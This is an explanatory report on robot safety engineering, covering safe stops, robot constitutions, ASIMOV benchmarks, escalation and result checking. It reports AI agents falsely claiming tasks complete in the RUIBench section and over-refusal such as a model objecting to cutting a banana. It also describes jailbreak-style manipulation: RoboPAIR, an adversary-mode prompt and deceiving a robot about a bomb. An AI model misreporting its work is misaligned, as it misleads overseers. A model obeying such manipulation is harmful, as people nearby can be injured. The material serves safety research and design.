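Replacing a command with zero seems cautious, but the effect depends on what the number controls:

| Command set to zero | Usual effect | When this is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the arm | The arm holds its position | It is tilting a jug of hot water, or pressing on a trapped hand |
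| Torque of the arm's motors | The motors stop supporting the arm | The arm sinks onto someone before the brakes engage |
| Force of the gripper | The gripper lets go | It is holding a 12 kg blank |
| Speed of the base | The robot stands still | It is blocking a fire door |

The same problem arises when an action becomes prohibited after it has started, as with the uncovered knife in the staff corridor. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. In one example, the robot is already holding a wine bottle that it is prohibited from placing on a rack. The models sometimes continued such tasks, and sometimes left them unfinished but dropped the bottle. Tests that begin before the robot has picked anything up can miss these failures, because a model that stops early never reaches the dangerous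 state.

The proposed solution trains the model to keep holding the object. In simulation, the trained models rarely completed the prohibited task, and the researchers recorded no drops or falls. The method is meant for tasks where holding is an appropriate response. It would be a poor choice for a container leaking acid, so the fallback specified in the envelope has to suit the object.

### Robot constitutions

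Until recently, programmers had no direct way to give a robot a rule that depended on meaning. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics because they were in English. A language model can process such rules. A robot constitution is a set of ordinary-language rules for safe behaviour that developers add to a model's prompt.

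The approach goes back to AutoRT, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, in which a language model controlled robots and criticised its own proposals. Its constitution contained rules about safety and about the robot's body. A rule about the body might state, for example, that the robot has only one arm. People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand, which Sermanet and colleagues consider too limited for the many rare dangers a robot can meet. They generate rules from images instead:

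1. They start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office.
2. A model suggests a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator produces the new scene.
3. The model writes several contexts for the scene, instructions with good, neutral and bad results, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. Software merges the rules, leaving out those that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.
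5. A model looks for situations in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule.

Asimov's first law, which prohibits injuring a human, illustrates the last step. A robot that followed it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

### The first ASIMOV benchmark

The same work introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise undesirable instructions. Its scenarios come from edited photographs, injury reports from US hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The validation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. The score is the share of a model's answers that match the human labels.

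Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested an adversary mode, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. Some of the results were:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
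| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A short set called "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two modes for the longest constitution in the table. In normal mode, that constitution was only 4.1 percentage points better than having none. Part of this difference may come from a change in the question. With a constitution, the model decided whether an instruction violated the rules. Without one, it decided whether the instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous.

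Long constitutions helped mainly in adversary mode. A specific rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" still works when the model's idea of good and bad is wrong. But hospital staff would struggle to check a 300,000-character constitution, about the length of a short novel, for contradictions. Amendments didn't always help, and ten rounds of them made Asimov's laws worse in both modes.

An accuracy of about 88% is too low for a model to be the only safeguard. Suppose a hospital robot receives 10,000 requests a month, 20 of them hazardous, and classifies 88% of each kind correctly. It would accept two or three hazardous requests and refuse about 1,200 harmless ones.

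The model also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In a live demonstration, it objected to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. A longer rule might fix this case, but another object could cause the same problem.

Another experiment used a second model to check commands from a robot's main model. It tested seven harmful driving commands, including one to hit a pedestrian, taken from RoboPAIR, an attack that manipulates language models into giving robots harmful instructions. Several versions of the checker caught all seven. This is limited evidence, because a checker that missed a third of such commands would still have about a 6% chance of catching all seven. The test also included no harmless commands, so a checker that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

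A constitution also can't help if the robot can't verify what people tell it. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tells a robot that the bomb on its back is a cake. Someone could deceive the hospital robot in the same way by labeling a box of morphine "dressings".

### Later versions of ASIMOV

ASIMOV-2.0 (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, September 2025) tests models on physical limits as well as dangerous situations. It uses 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 generated images with constraints. For example, a model might be told that each arm can lift 10 kg and asked to point to the objects the robot can lift safely. Pointing to even one object that breaks the constraint counts as a violation.

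GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of text scenarios on average. They did worse at judging how an action would affect the risk, which the best model got right in 74% of cases. Recognising danger in videos was also harder, with accuracy 40% lower than in text for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1.

On the image test, the models violated the constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the most common errors concerned the shape and type of the gripper. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test, so these rates don't describe current systems. But the results show that a model can name a danger correctly in text and still choose the wrong object in an image. Jindal and colleagues also added just 200 examples with structured reasoning to a robotics model's training, which reduced its violation rate below that of every other model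 they tested.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests models that give tasks to a robot's movement system and supervise it. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced it in July. The four abilities listed in Google DeepMind's *Evals* correspond closely to parts of an operating envelope:

| Ability that ASIMOV-Agentic tests | Part of the envelope |
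|---|---|
| Refusing tasks that violate operational constraints | Prohibited actions |
| Intervening after hardware faults or when people are too close | Stop triggers |
| Keeping infeasible or unfamiliar tasks from the movement model | Conditions |
| Asking people about unclear instructions or scenes | Requests for clarification |

This matches real robots better than asking whether a sentence describes something undesirable, because the model also has to act on its answer. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newest model for such supervision outperforms other leading models in the company's own evaluations of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

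Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A hospital could perhaps use the model to plan routine deliveries, but it shouldn't rely on the model's refusals to enforce a prohibition.

### Turning general rules into specific constraints

With a constitution, a single model often has to interpret a rule and apply it in one step. RoboGuard separates the two. It first turns general rules into constraints for the current situation and then checks the robot's plan against them. Suppose a hospital's rule is "do not block escape routes" and the robot's map shows a fire door, D12, at the end of the corridor. With the operator G ("always"), the constraint could be:

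G ¬(the robot is parked within 1.5 m of D12)

Ordinary software can check a plan against this constraint and will give the same answer every time. People can read the constraint before the robot moves. The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into a constraint. If the map doesn't include the fire door, the robot gets no constraint, and a plan to park in front of the door will pass the check.

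Other systems check proposed actions in similar ways. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists Safety Chip, which checks actions against rules about time and prompts the model for a new plan if it blocks an action. RoboSafe also uses the robot's recent history, which could help with the blanket from the isolation room.

Qin and colleagues compared their own checks with filters modelled on AutoRT and RoboGuard in simulated trials for *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. All the methods were equally good at stopping unauthorised actions before they began. But the simulation's rules were clear-cut, so the trials couldn't show which method is best at interpreting vague rules.

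### How often models refuse hazardous tasks

SafeAgentBench, an early attempt to measure refusals, tested nine language-model agents on hazardous household tasks in a simulator, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Qin and colleagues report that even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the tasks. This figure comes from an earlier generation of models, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for current robots.

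*When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a more recent experiment by Sun and Zhang (2026) that is also worrying, but very small. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm and completed the harmful outcome in all five tasks, each tried once. A model that refused 45% of such tasks would still complete all five about 1 time in 20. The paper cites the experiment in a discussion of deliberate attacks, so the result may not apply to ordinary requests.

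A robot can also carry out a harmless task dangerously, for example by knocking something over while putting a coffee pot on the stove. The same paper reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated movements against safety rules. Models that completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In another simulator, RoboCasa, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. A high refusal rate would not have prevented these violations if the tasks were acceptable.

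Reports of refusal rates also need to include false refusals, for the same reason that the keep-out zone needed a count of completed tasks. A hospital could test its robot with pairs of similar requests, such as "put the towel on the stove" and "put the towel on the rail". A robot that refuses both is no better at recognising the danger than one that accepts both.

### Why a list of prohibitions has gaps

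Even a robot that obeyed every prohibition could cause harm that none of them covers. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whether an action is harmful depends on its context.
2. Nobody can list all the contexts in advance.
3. A list of prohibitions covers only the contexts its authors thought of.

So every list leaves out some harmful actions. Sermanet and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect constitution can't exist because nobody can fully predict the future.

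Whether an action is appropriate usually depends on the robot's task. In one published example, using a chainsaw on a table leg is appropriate for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Harm from contact is a partial exception, because suitable limits on speed and force can prevent it whatever the robot is trying to do. Those limits can't prevent other harms, such as a robot giving someone the wrong drug.

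The third premise is too strong, because a general rule also covers contexts that its authors never considered. "Do not move while the gate is open" applies to every worker, every blank and every hour of the day. If *H* is the set of harmful combinations of action and context, and *L* is the set that the list prohibits, the list is complete when:

*H* ⊆ *L*

A list that prohibits everything meets this requirement but makes the robot useless. A more convincing version of the argument is that no list can cover all of *H*, use only conditions the robot can check, and still let the robot do its job. This is plausible for the hospital robot, which encounters new people and objects every day, but less so for the loading arm, which has only a few approved parts.

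Under default-prohibit, the people writing the specification don't have to foresee every dangerous skill. But permissions are general too, so they can cover harmful cases. "Bring a patient a glass of water" is almost always harmless, but not if the patient has to fast before an operation. Replacing missing prohibitions with permissions that may be too broad is still an improvement, because people can review 20 permitted skills more easily than everything a robot might do.

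Another reply is to use a general principle, such as "do not harm patients", and let a model apply it. The principle covers the fasting patient even if nobody thought of that case. But the model needs the information that the patient is fasting, which a camera can't show. Even with the facts, it may misjudge them, as it did with the banana. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a constitution takes common sense, so the principle can only be as reliable as the model that applies it.

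Combining these measures leaves fewer gaps than using any one alone. For example, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safety, each of which can stop a hazard that gets past another. The glass of water could still get past all three, because the action is permitted, the movement is gentle and the request looks harmless.

The hospital can close this gap by adding the condition "the patient's record contains no fasting order", but only after someone has thought of it. Until then, a safer rule would let the robot bring water only to a nurse, who knows which patients are allowed to drink.

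## When the robot must stop or call for help

A robot can start an action with every condition met and still run into trouble halfway through. The envelope therefore needs triggers, which are measured events or thresholds that oblige the robot to slow, stop, retreat or call a person. An invariant states only what must stay true during an action. A trigger also specifies what the robot does when that changes, how quickly, and who decides that the problem is over. Two illustrative entries for the hospital robot are:

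| Field | Obstacle in the path | Failed attempts at a door handle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored assumption | The floor ahead is free for as far as the robot needs to stop | The gripper can turn this handle |
| Signal and update rate | Base scanner, 20 readings a second | Number of failures, updated after each attempt |
| Threshold | An object within 0.8 m at 1 m/s | Three failures in a row |
| Response | Stop | Release the handle, back away and tell the ward |
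| Deadline | Standing still within 1.2 s | Clear of the door within 10 s |
| Who may clear it | The robot, after the path has been free for 2 s | The nurse in charge or a technician |

The first field is for whoever clears the trigger. If the entry contained only "three failures", a nurse could reset the counter and send the robot back to a handle it can't turn.

If the monitoring software crashes, none of the triggers it evaluates will work, so its failure needs a separate trigger. A separate safety controller can check for a signal from the software every 0.1 s and stop the robot if none arrives. Qin and colleagues recommend this kind of watchdog for their governance layer.

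### Slow signs of trouble

Some problems build up without any single alarming measurement, so the monitor in Qin and colleagues' design also tracks task progress, timeouts, retries and failed postconditions.

Repeated failures soon become strong evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the hospital robot turns a working handle on 90% of attempts, and 1 handle in 100 is broken and never turns. After one failure, the probability that the handle is broken is about 9%. After two it is 50%, and after three it is 91%. A limit of three attempts is sensible here, since a fourth would mostly waste time or damage the door. The robot has to count failures per handle rather than per request, or the planner could reset the count by issuing the same request again.

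A robot can use rising uncertainty as a warning that it is approaching a limit. If its position is uncertain by 8 cm, the limit is 15 cm and the uncertainty grows by 2 cm per metre travelled, the robot can go another 3.5 m before it reaches the limit. It can use that distance to slow down and reach a lay-by instead of stopping in the middle of the corridor.

Gradual wear is harder to see because each measurement looks almost normal. A cumulative sum adds up small deviations:

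*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *k*)

Here *x*ₙ is the measurement on day *n* and *k* is slightly above its normal value. Suppose the loading arm normally stops from 1 m/s in 0.40 s, and the integrator sets *k* to 0.42 s. If worn brakes raise the stopping time to 0.45 s, the sum grows by 0.03 s a day and reaches a limit of 0.15 s on the fifth day. A limit of 0.50 s on each day's stopping time would never have raised an alarm. The response can be mild, such as lowering the arm's speed and calling a technician.

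### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for three kinds of stop. A person starts an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, to avert immediate danger. A safety device or safety function starts a protective stop, for example when a scanner detects the worker beside the loading arm. A normal stop ends or interrupts ordinary work, for example at the end of a shift.

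These names describe why the robot stops. The stop category, which comes from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, describes what happens to the power:

| Category | What happens | Loading arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | The brakes grip wherever the arm happens to be, possibly off its path |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a halt, then the power goes off | The arm brakes along its path, and the brakes then hold it |
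| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a halt, and the power stays on | The arm holds its position and can continue quickly |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 works even if the motor controller is faulty, but a load can sink before the brakes grip. If it fell freely for 0.1 s, it would drop about 5 cm, enough to crush a hand under the gripper. Category 1 avoids this drop, but only if the controller works, so designers usually add a timer that cuts the power if the controlled stop takes too long.

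After a category 2 stop, a software fault could still make the arm move, because its motors have power. A safety function called monitored standstill checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. This lets the worker refill the tray beside a powered arm, without a full restart after every refill.

### Graded responses

Stopping is only one possible response to a trigger. An envelope can choose among six:

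| Response | Suitable when | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Someone is nearby but not in the path | The robot is already too close to stop in time |
| Pause | Someone is crossing the path | The robot is blocking a lift or a fire door |
| Retreat | A door has jammed | The space behind the robot is occupied |
| Put down the load | The grip is weakening | No free support is within reach |
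| Hand over to a person | The sensors can't settle the question | Nobody can answer in time |
| Cut the power | The motors or their controller are faulty | The motors are holding something up |

Agility Robotics applies this idea to Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot it announced in September 2026. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, if someone comes too close, a separate safety controller makes the robot move around them, stop or sit down. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told TecnoAndroid (*Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*) that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. These descriptions come from the company, and customers can't use the robot until 2027, so they show how Agility intends it to react, not how reliably it does.

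A response can also fail. In simulated trials by Qin and colleagues, returning to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to reverse. The envelope should therefore name a second response to use if the first doesn't finish by its deadline. For example, if the hospital robot can't back away from a jammed door within 10 s, it could release the handle, stay where it is and call a nurse.

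### When stopping is dangerous

The minimal-risk condition is the state with the lowest achievable risk when a task can't go on. If *R* is the set of states the robot can still reach in time with the functions that still work, the minimal-risk condition is:

*s** = argmin risk(*s*), for *s* in *R*

Each fault can make *R* smaller, so the best available state depends on what has failed. Moving to that state also carries risk. No single response is safe for every robot, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the appropriate response as a "task-dependent minimum-risk transition".

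| Situation | Minimal-risk condition | If the robot can't reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing humanoid | Seated on the floor with its arms folded and its power off | Fall away from people, with the legs folding under the body |
| Robot supporting a patient | The patient's weight is on a bed or chair, and the robot is still | Lock the base, keep supporting the patient and call staff at once |
| Arm holding hot liquid | The container is upright on a stable surface, and the gripper is open | Hold the container upright and still, and keep people away |

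A humanoid needs power to stay upright. In a simple model, an unpowered robot with straight legs and its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor would tilt from 2° to 30° in about one second. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, according to techAU. If its centre of mass were at that height, a fall could release about 1,100 J, more than 20 times the energy of a 100 kg hospital robot driving at 1 m/s. If its centre of mass were at 0.4 m, a fall could release about 500 J.

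An ordinary category 0 emergency stop would therefore create the hazard it should prevent. A category 1 stop could work better if the robot sits down in a controlled way before the power goes off. The robot has to keep enough charge to finish sitting down, so low battery has to trigger a stop early.

A robot can't sit down if a leg has failed. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, and collapses onto itself if it can't. Mint also describes Dexmate's alternative, a wheeled base with the battery and electronics low down. The hospital robot has a similar advantage because it normally stays upright without power.

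A patient may lean on the hospital robot even if its envelope prohibits it from lifting or supporting people. If someone who feels faint grabs the arm, the arm gives way if the motors lose power, and the patient falls if the base retreats to keep its distance. An unexpected downward force of 50 N on the arm could trigger the robot to lock its wheels, hold the arm still and call a nurse. Holding still only helps temporarily, because the patient may not be able to stand for long. A robot built to support patients should be able to lower them slowly onto a seat, and its brakes should hold the arm during a power cut.

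Brakes can also cause harm by holding a robot arm in place. If the loading arm has trapped the worker's hand, cutting the power may lock the arm in that position. ISO 10218-1 therefore has separate clauses on holding a position, on power loss and on moving the robot without drive power. The worker's colleagues need to know how to move the arm without drive power before an accident happens.

A robot holding a jug of hot water can spill it by stopping the wrong way. While the jug decelerates at *a*, the surface of the water tilts by about arctan(*a*/*g*). At 2.5 m/s², that is 14°, which raises the water by 1.3 cm at the edge of a jug 10 cm wide. At 10 m/s², the tilt is about 46° and the water rises by 5 cm, before counting any waves. If the arm stops while pouring, the jug stays tilted and the water keeps flowing, so the arm should turn the jug upright and put it down before stopping. However,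 if a person is about to collide with the arm, the protective stop may have to take priority, so the envelope should also limit how full the jug can be.

### ISO 25785-1

The existing factory standards don't settle how a balancing robot should stop, so ISO is preparing a new one, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as needing active control to stay balanced and possibly becoming unstable without power. The term includes humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

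The standard is still a draft. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that work officially began in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, which would mean publication in about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. ISO's project page lists a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means consultation has begun. In September, TecnoAndroid reported that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that member countries would then vote on it.

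European manufacturers need an answer sooner, because the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about 16 months before the planned publication. According to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), no harmonised standard fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid. Until one does, manufacturers have to justify the fallback for a power failure in their own risk assessments.

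Even when finished, the standard won't cover a balancing robot that supports hospital patients, because ISO excludes robots in non-industrial environments. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metals and acids. Boiling water isn't among those examples, but an integrator shouldn't assume that the standard covers it. A planned second part will deal with integrating these robots into applications.

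### What a person has time to decide

A robot that keeps driving while it waits 20 seconds for a human response travels 20 m at 1 m/s, and 6 m even at 0.3 m/s. Twenty seconds is a realistic delay, because people in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16.3 seconds just to judge a short request already on their screens.

A person can decide only if the robot's situation stays safe for longer than the person needs:

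*t*notice + *t*understand + *t*act < *t*safe

The left side should be a slow response, such as one that only 1 in 100 people exceed, because the average says little about a nurse who is busy with another patient. When the inequality is false, protection has to come from the robot or from equipment beside it:

| Situation | Time available | Local response | What a person can decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
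| A child runs in front of the hospital robot | Less than a second | Stop | Whether to send it another way |
| The loading arm's gripper loses air pressure | About 3 s | Lower the blank onto a support | Whether the blank is still usable |
| A humanoid loses its balance | About a second | Recover, or fall in a controlled way | Whether it may stand up again |
| The hospital robot finds a door locked | Several minutes | Wait out of the way | Whether to wait, return or get a key |

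Local protection also has to work without the network. If the robot sends its scanner data to a server and waits for a stop command, a lost connection in a lift removes the protection. A person can still press the emergency stop, but the envelope shouldn't depend on someone doing so.

The robot can often give itself more time to get help by reaching its minimal-risk condition before it asks. If the hospital robot stops in a lay-by before it calls a nurse, a 20-second wait delays its task, but the robot doesn't travel any further in that time. A humanoid that stops but stays standing gains little time because it needs its battery and motors to balance, so it should sit down before a long wait.

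### What a handover message must contain

Escalation passes a decision or control from the robot to a person with the authority to take it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that intervention offers limited protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to use it. "Robot 12 needs assistance" provides none of these. A better message would be:

"Robot 12 is standing outside ward 4 with its brakes on, carrying sealed morphine box 0417. The ward door didn't open after three attempts. The robot can't determine whether the door is locked or jammed. The approval for this box expires at 14:20. The nurse in charge can take the box, send the robot back to the pharmacy or tell it to wait. If nobody answers by 14:10, the robot will return to the pharmacy."

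The message gives the robot's location and physical state, its load, the trigger, what it has tried and what it doesn't know. It then lists the choices, who may make them, how long the decision can wait and what happens if nobody answers. The 14:10 deadline leaves ten minutes for the return trip before the approval expires. If the robot is holding hot water or supporting a patient, the message should begin with the immediate danger, because the recipient may read only the first line.

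After sending the message, the robot has to maintain its safe state until a person accepts the handover. Otherwise, it may give up control while the person believes the robot is still in control. If several nurses receive the call, the system should assign it to the first who accepts and inform the others. ISO 10218-1 lists "single-point-of-control" among its safety functions, and the same principle is useful here. While a nurse steers the hospital robot by hand, the planner must not be able to send it driving commands. The speed limits and the scanner's stop zone should remain active, since a person can also steer a robot into somebody.

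### Conditions for restarting

After the cause disappears, the robot isn't necessarily ready to continue. ISO lists the start/restart interlock and the reset as safety functions of their own. The interlock keeps the robot from starting until someone has reset it. For a stop that a person has to clear, an envelope could require these steps:

1. The person finds the cause and confirms that the monitored assumption is true again.
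2. They check that nobody is in the danger zone, from a place where they can see all of it.
3. The robot checks its position, its load and the preconditions of the next action.
4. The software confirms that any approval is still valid.
5. The person gives a separate command to start.

The reset and the start command must be separate, so that clearing a fault can't set the arm moving. The worker in OSHA's example was struck because cleaning a sensor had the same effect as a start command. The third step matters after a long pause. If a nurse has taken the drip stand away while the robot waited, it should make a new plan instead of finishing its grasp.

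After stopping for an ordinary obstacle, the hospital robot can restart by itself once the path has been free for 2 s. Requiring all five steps whenever someone crosses a corridor would make it useless. After a collision, a fall or an emergency stop, a person should clear the robot to restart. The envelope should also limit automatic restarts. If the robot stops for the same obstacle five times in ten minutes, it should choose another route or ask for help.

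### The simulated trials by Qin and colleagues

Qin and colleagues tested their governance layer in 1,000 randomised trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base. In about half of the trials, the robot attempted an unauthorised action. In the others, the software introduced a problem during an authorised action, choosing equally among six types: too much force, too much speed, too many retries, a failed postcondition, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming too close. The main results were:

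| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The full layer's advantage comes from what it does after an action starts. Removing its monitor reduced detection to zero. Removing the part that manages recovery reduced successful recoveries from 93.0% to 31.1% in that set of trials.

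The 61.3% detection rate follows almost directly from a number that the researchers chose. They gave the monitor a sensitivity *s*, the probability of detecting a violation in one check. The four environment profiles had sensitivities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and were equally common. Their second proposition states that the expected detection rate is the weighted average:

Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ = (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.60

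Qin and colleagues acknowledged the risk of circularity and repeated the trials at different sensitivity settings. Detection rose from 0% at a sensitivity of 0 to 96.4% at a sensitivity of 1, so the outcome depends on the setting. The trials don't show what sensitivity a real monitor would achieve.

Repeated checks could help a real monitor detect violations. If each check detects a violation with probability *s* and the errors are independent, *k* checks will detect it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. With *s* = 0.3, ten checks would detect it 97% of the time. But the errors often aren't independent, since a scanner that misses a glass door usually misses it in the next reading too.

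The figure for unsafe continuation may also be too favourable. The researchers put it at 22.2% of violations, but it would be 38.7% if they had counted every violation the monitor missed. The evaluation apparently didn't count it as unsafe when the robot continued near a person while the monitor was set to ignore people. At sensitivities up to 0.6, 20.4% of violations were neither detected nor counted as unsafe, compared with only 3.6% at 0.8. The monitor checks for people only at sensitivities above 0.7, and people coming too close made up one sixth of the violations, which matches the difference.

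The first proposition is that no action starts until its request has passed both checks. The proof relies on the architecture having only one channel to the motors, which runs through both checks, so a refusal at either stops the request. An audit of 240,000 decision logs found no request that had bypassed the checks.

The 17 unauthorised actions that got through had passed both checks, for example because the robot used a registered skill in the wrong environment. A real robot may have other command channels, such as a technician's tablet, a joystick or the manufacturer's remote service connection. The integrator has to route each of these through the checks or disable it during normal service. The safety controller needs its own connection to the motors, but that connection should only be able to stop the robot.

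### False stops and missed hazards

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer hazards but stops the robot more often when there is no hazard. Qin and colleagues chose lower sensitivities for some profiles to limit false alarms. They don't report the monitor's false-alarm rate, so their results show the benefit of higher sensitivity but not how many more false alarms it causes.

Suppose the hospital robot has 1,000 encounters a day, 2 of them hazardous, and the integrator can choose between two thresholds:

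| Threshold | Hazards detected | False alarm rate | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 80% | 1% | 0.4 a day | 10 a day |
| More sensitive | 95% | 8% | 0.1 a day | 80 a day |

The more sensitive threshold catches about one more hazard every three days, but also produces 70 more false alarms a day. If the robot slows down for 3 s at each alarm, the extra false alarms take up 3.5 minutes a day. If it calls a nurse who needs 33 s each time, they take up almost 40 minutes of the nurse's day. If the robot is a humanoid that sits down and stands up again at every alarm, each false alarm adds a chance of falling.

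The best threshold therefore depends on the response. If *p* is the probability of a hazard, *L* the loss that the response would prevent and *C* the cost of a false alarm, responding is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If the possible loss is €1,000, a slowdown that costs 10 cents is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above about 0.01%. Cutting the power and calling a technician for €200 is worthwhile only above about 17%. The hospital robot can therefore slow down at the first weak sign and wait for stronger evidence before cutting the power, provided that slowing down leaves enough time to collect that evidence. When a person may already be within the stopping distance, the robot has to stop without waiting, even though some stops will be unnecessary.

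## Checking that an action achieved its result

A robot can finish an action without setting off a single trigger and still not have done its job. Suppose the hospital robot pushes the supply-room door shut behind it. The arm completes its push and the software reports "succeeded", but the head of a mop is stuck in the gap and the latch hasn't engaged. An envelope has to keep three questions apart:

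| Question | Closing the supply-room door | Placing a blank in the chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Did the command finish? | The arm completed its push | The gripper opened and withdrew |
| Did the intended change happen? | The door is latched | The blank sits flat in the chuck |
| Did the action harm anything else? | Nobody is locked inside | The arm scratched neither the chuck nor the blank |

The robot's software can answer the first question by itself. Answering the second requires measuring the door or the blank. The third is the hardest because it concerns things that are not mentioned in the task.

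The robot has to measure before and after an action to check that something changed. Suppose it has to put a box of gloves in a cupboard that already holds identical boxes. A camera that detects gloves there afterwards would confirm the delivery even if it never took place. If the robot counts four boxes before and five afterwards, that is good evidence of a delivery, provided nobody else used the cupboard in between.

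### What a postcondition has to contain

A postcondition is a statement that must be true after an action for it to count as done. Two illustrative entries are:

| Field | The door is closed | The blank is seated |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | State of the latch | Gap between the blank and the chuck |
| Tolerance | None: the latch is engaged or it isn't | Up to 0.05 mm |
| Time window | Within 10 s of the push, and for at least 2 s | Within 1 s of clamping, before the spindle starts |
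| Source of the measurement | Sensor in the door frame | Air-pressure sensor in the machine tool |
| Side effects to check | Nobody is in the room; the force stayed below 30 N | The gripper is empty; no loose part is in the machine |
| If the check fails | Push once more, then call the nurse in charge | Reseat once, then set the blank aside and call the worker |
| If the result is uncertain | Treat the door as open and ask someone to look | Keep the spindle locked |

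The time window needs both a beginning and an end. Half a second after the push, the door may still be swinging, so an early check could wrongly record a failure. After ten minutes, a passing nurse may have closed the door, and a check would wrongly attribute this to the robot. Requiring the latch to stay engaged for 2 s detects a door that bounces open again.

An uncertain result needs its own entry because repeating an action can be harmful. If the robot can't determine whether it has delivered a patient's evening dose, a second delivery could lead to a double dose. Retrying is reasonable for an action like pushing a closed door, because pushing it again does no damage.

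### Why the robot's own report isn't enough

The field that people most easily leave out is the source of the measurement. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, tested how well AI agents judge their own work. They gave two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, control of simulated robot arms and 30 tasks, such as building a toy house from a picture. Each agent had to decide for itself when it was done, while separate software scored the actual outcome:

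| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the agent declared complete | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another look at the scene | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The last two rows come from a later analysis of 23 of the tasks. The judge was a model that saw only the final images the agent had already received. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model, started afresh. So the agent usually had evidence of the failure, but either didn't look again or didn't draw the right conclusion. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a task the agent had completed.

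Having a separate evaluator check the result is better than no check, but it can misread the same blurred image in the same way. A latch sensor provides better evidence because it fails for different reasons than a camera does. The robot's data about its own position is poor evidence that an action succeeded. *ReViP* (2026) describes "false completion" in learned robot policies and attributes it to an imbalance between vision and this position data. In one of its tests, the robot is made to drop the object partway through the task. A policy that relies too heavily on arm position can continue to the shelf and make the placing motion while the object is on the floor.

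Checking each step doesn't establish that the whole task succeeded. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement, and these agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. Most failed runs still ended in a completion claim. This happened in 14 of 16 failed runs (87.5%) when the software didn't report failed steps to the agent, 13 of 16 (81.2%) when it did, and 15 of 20 (75.0%) when it also retried them. The number of false claims hardly changed, and each variant had only 60 runs.

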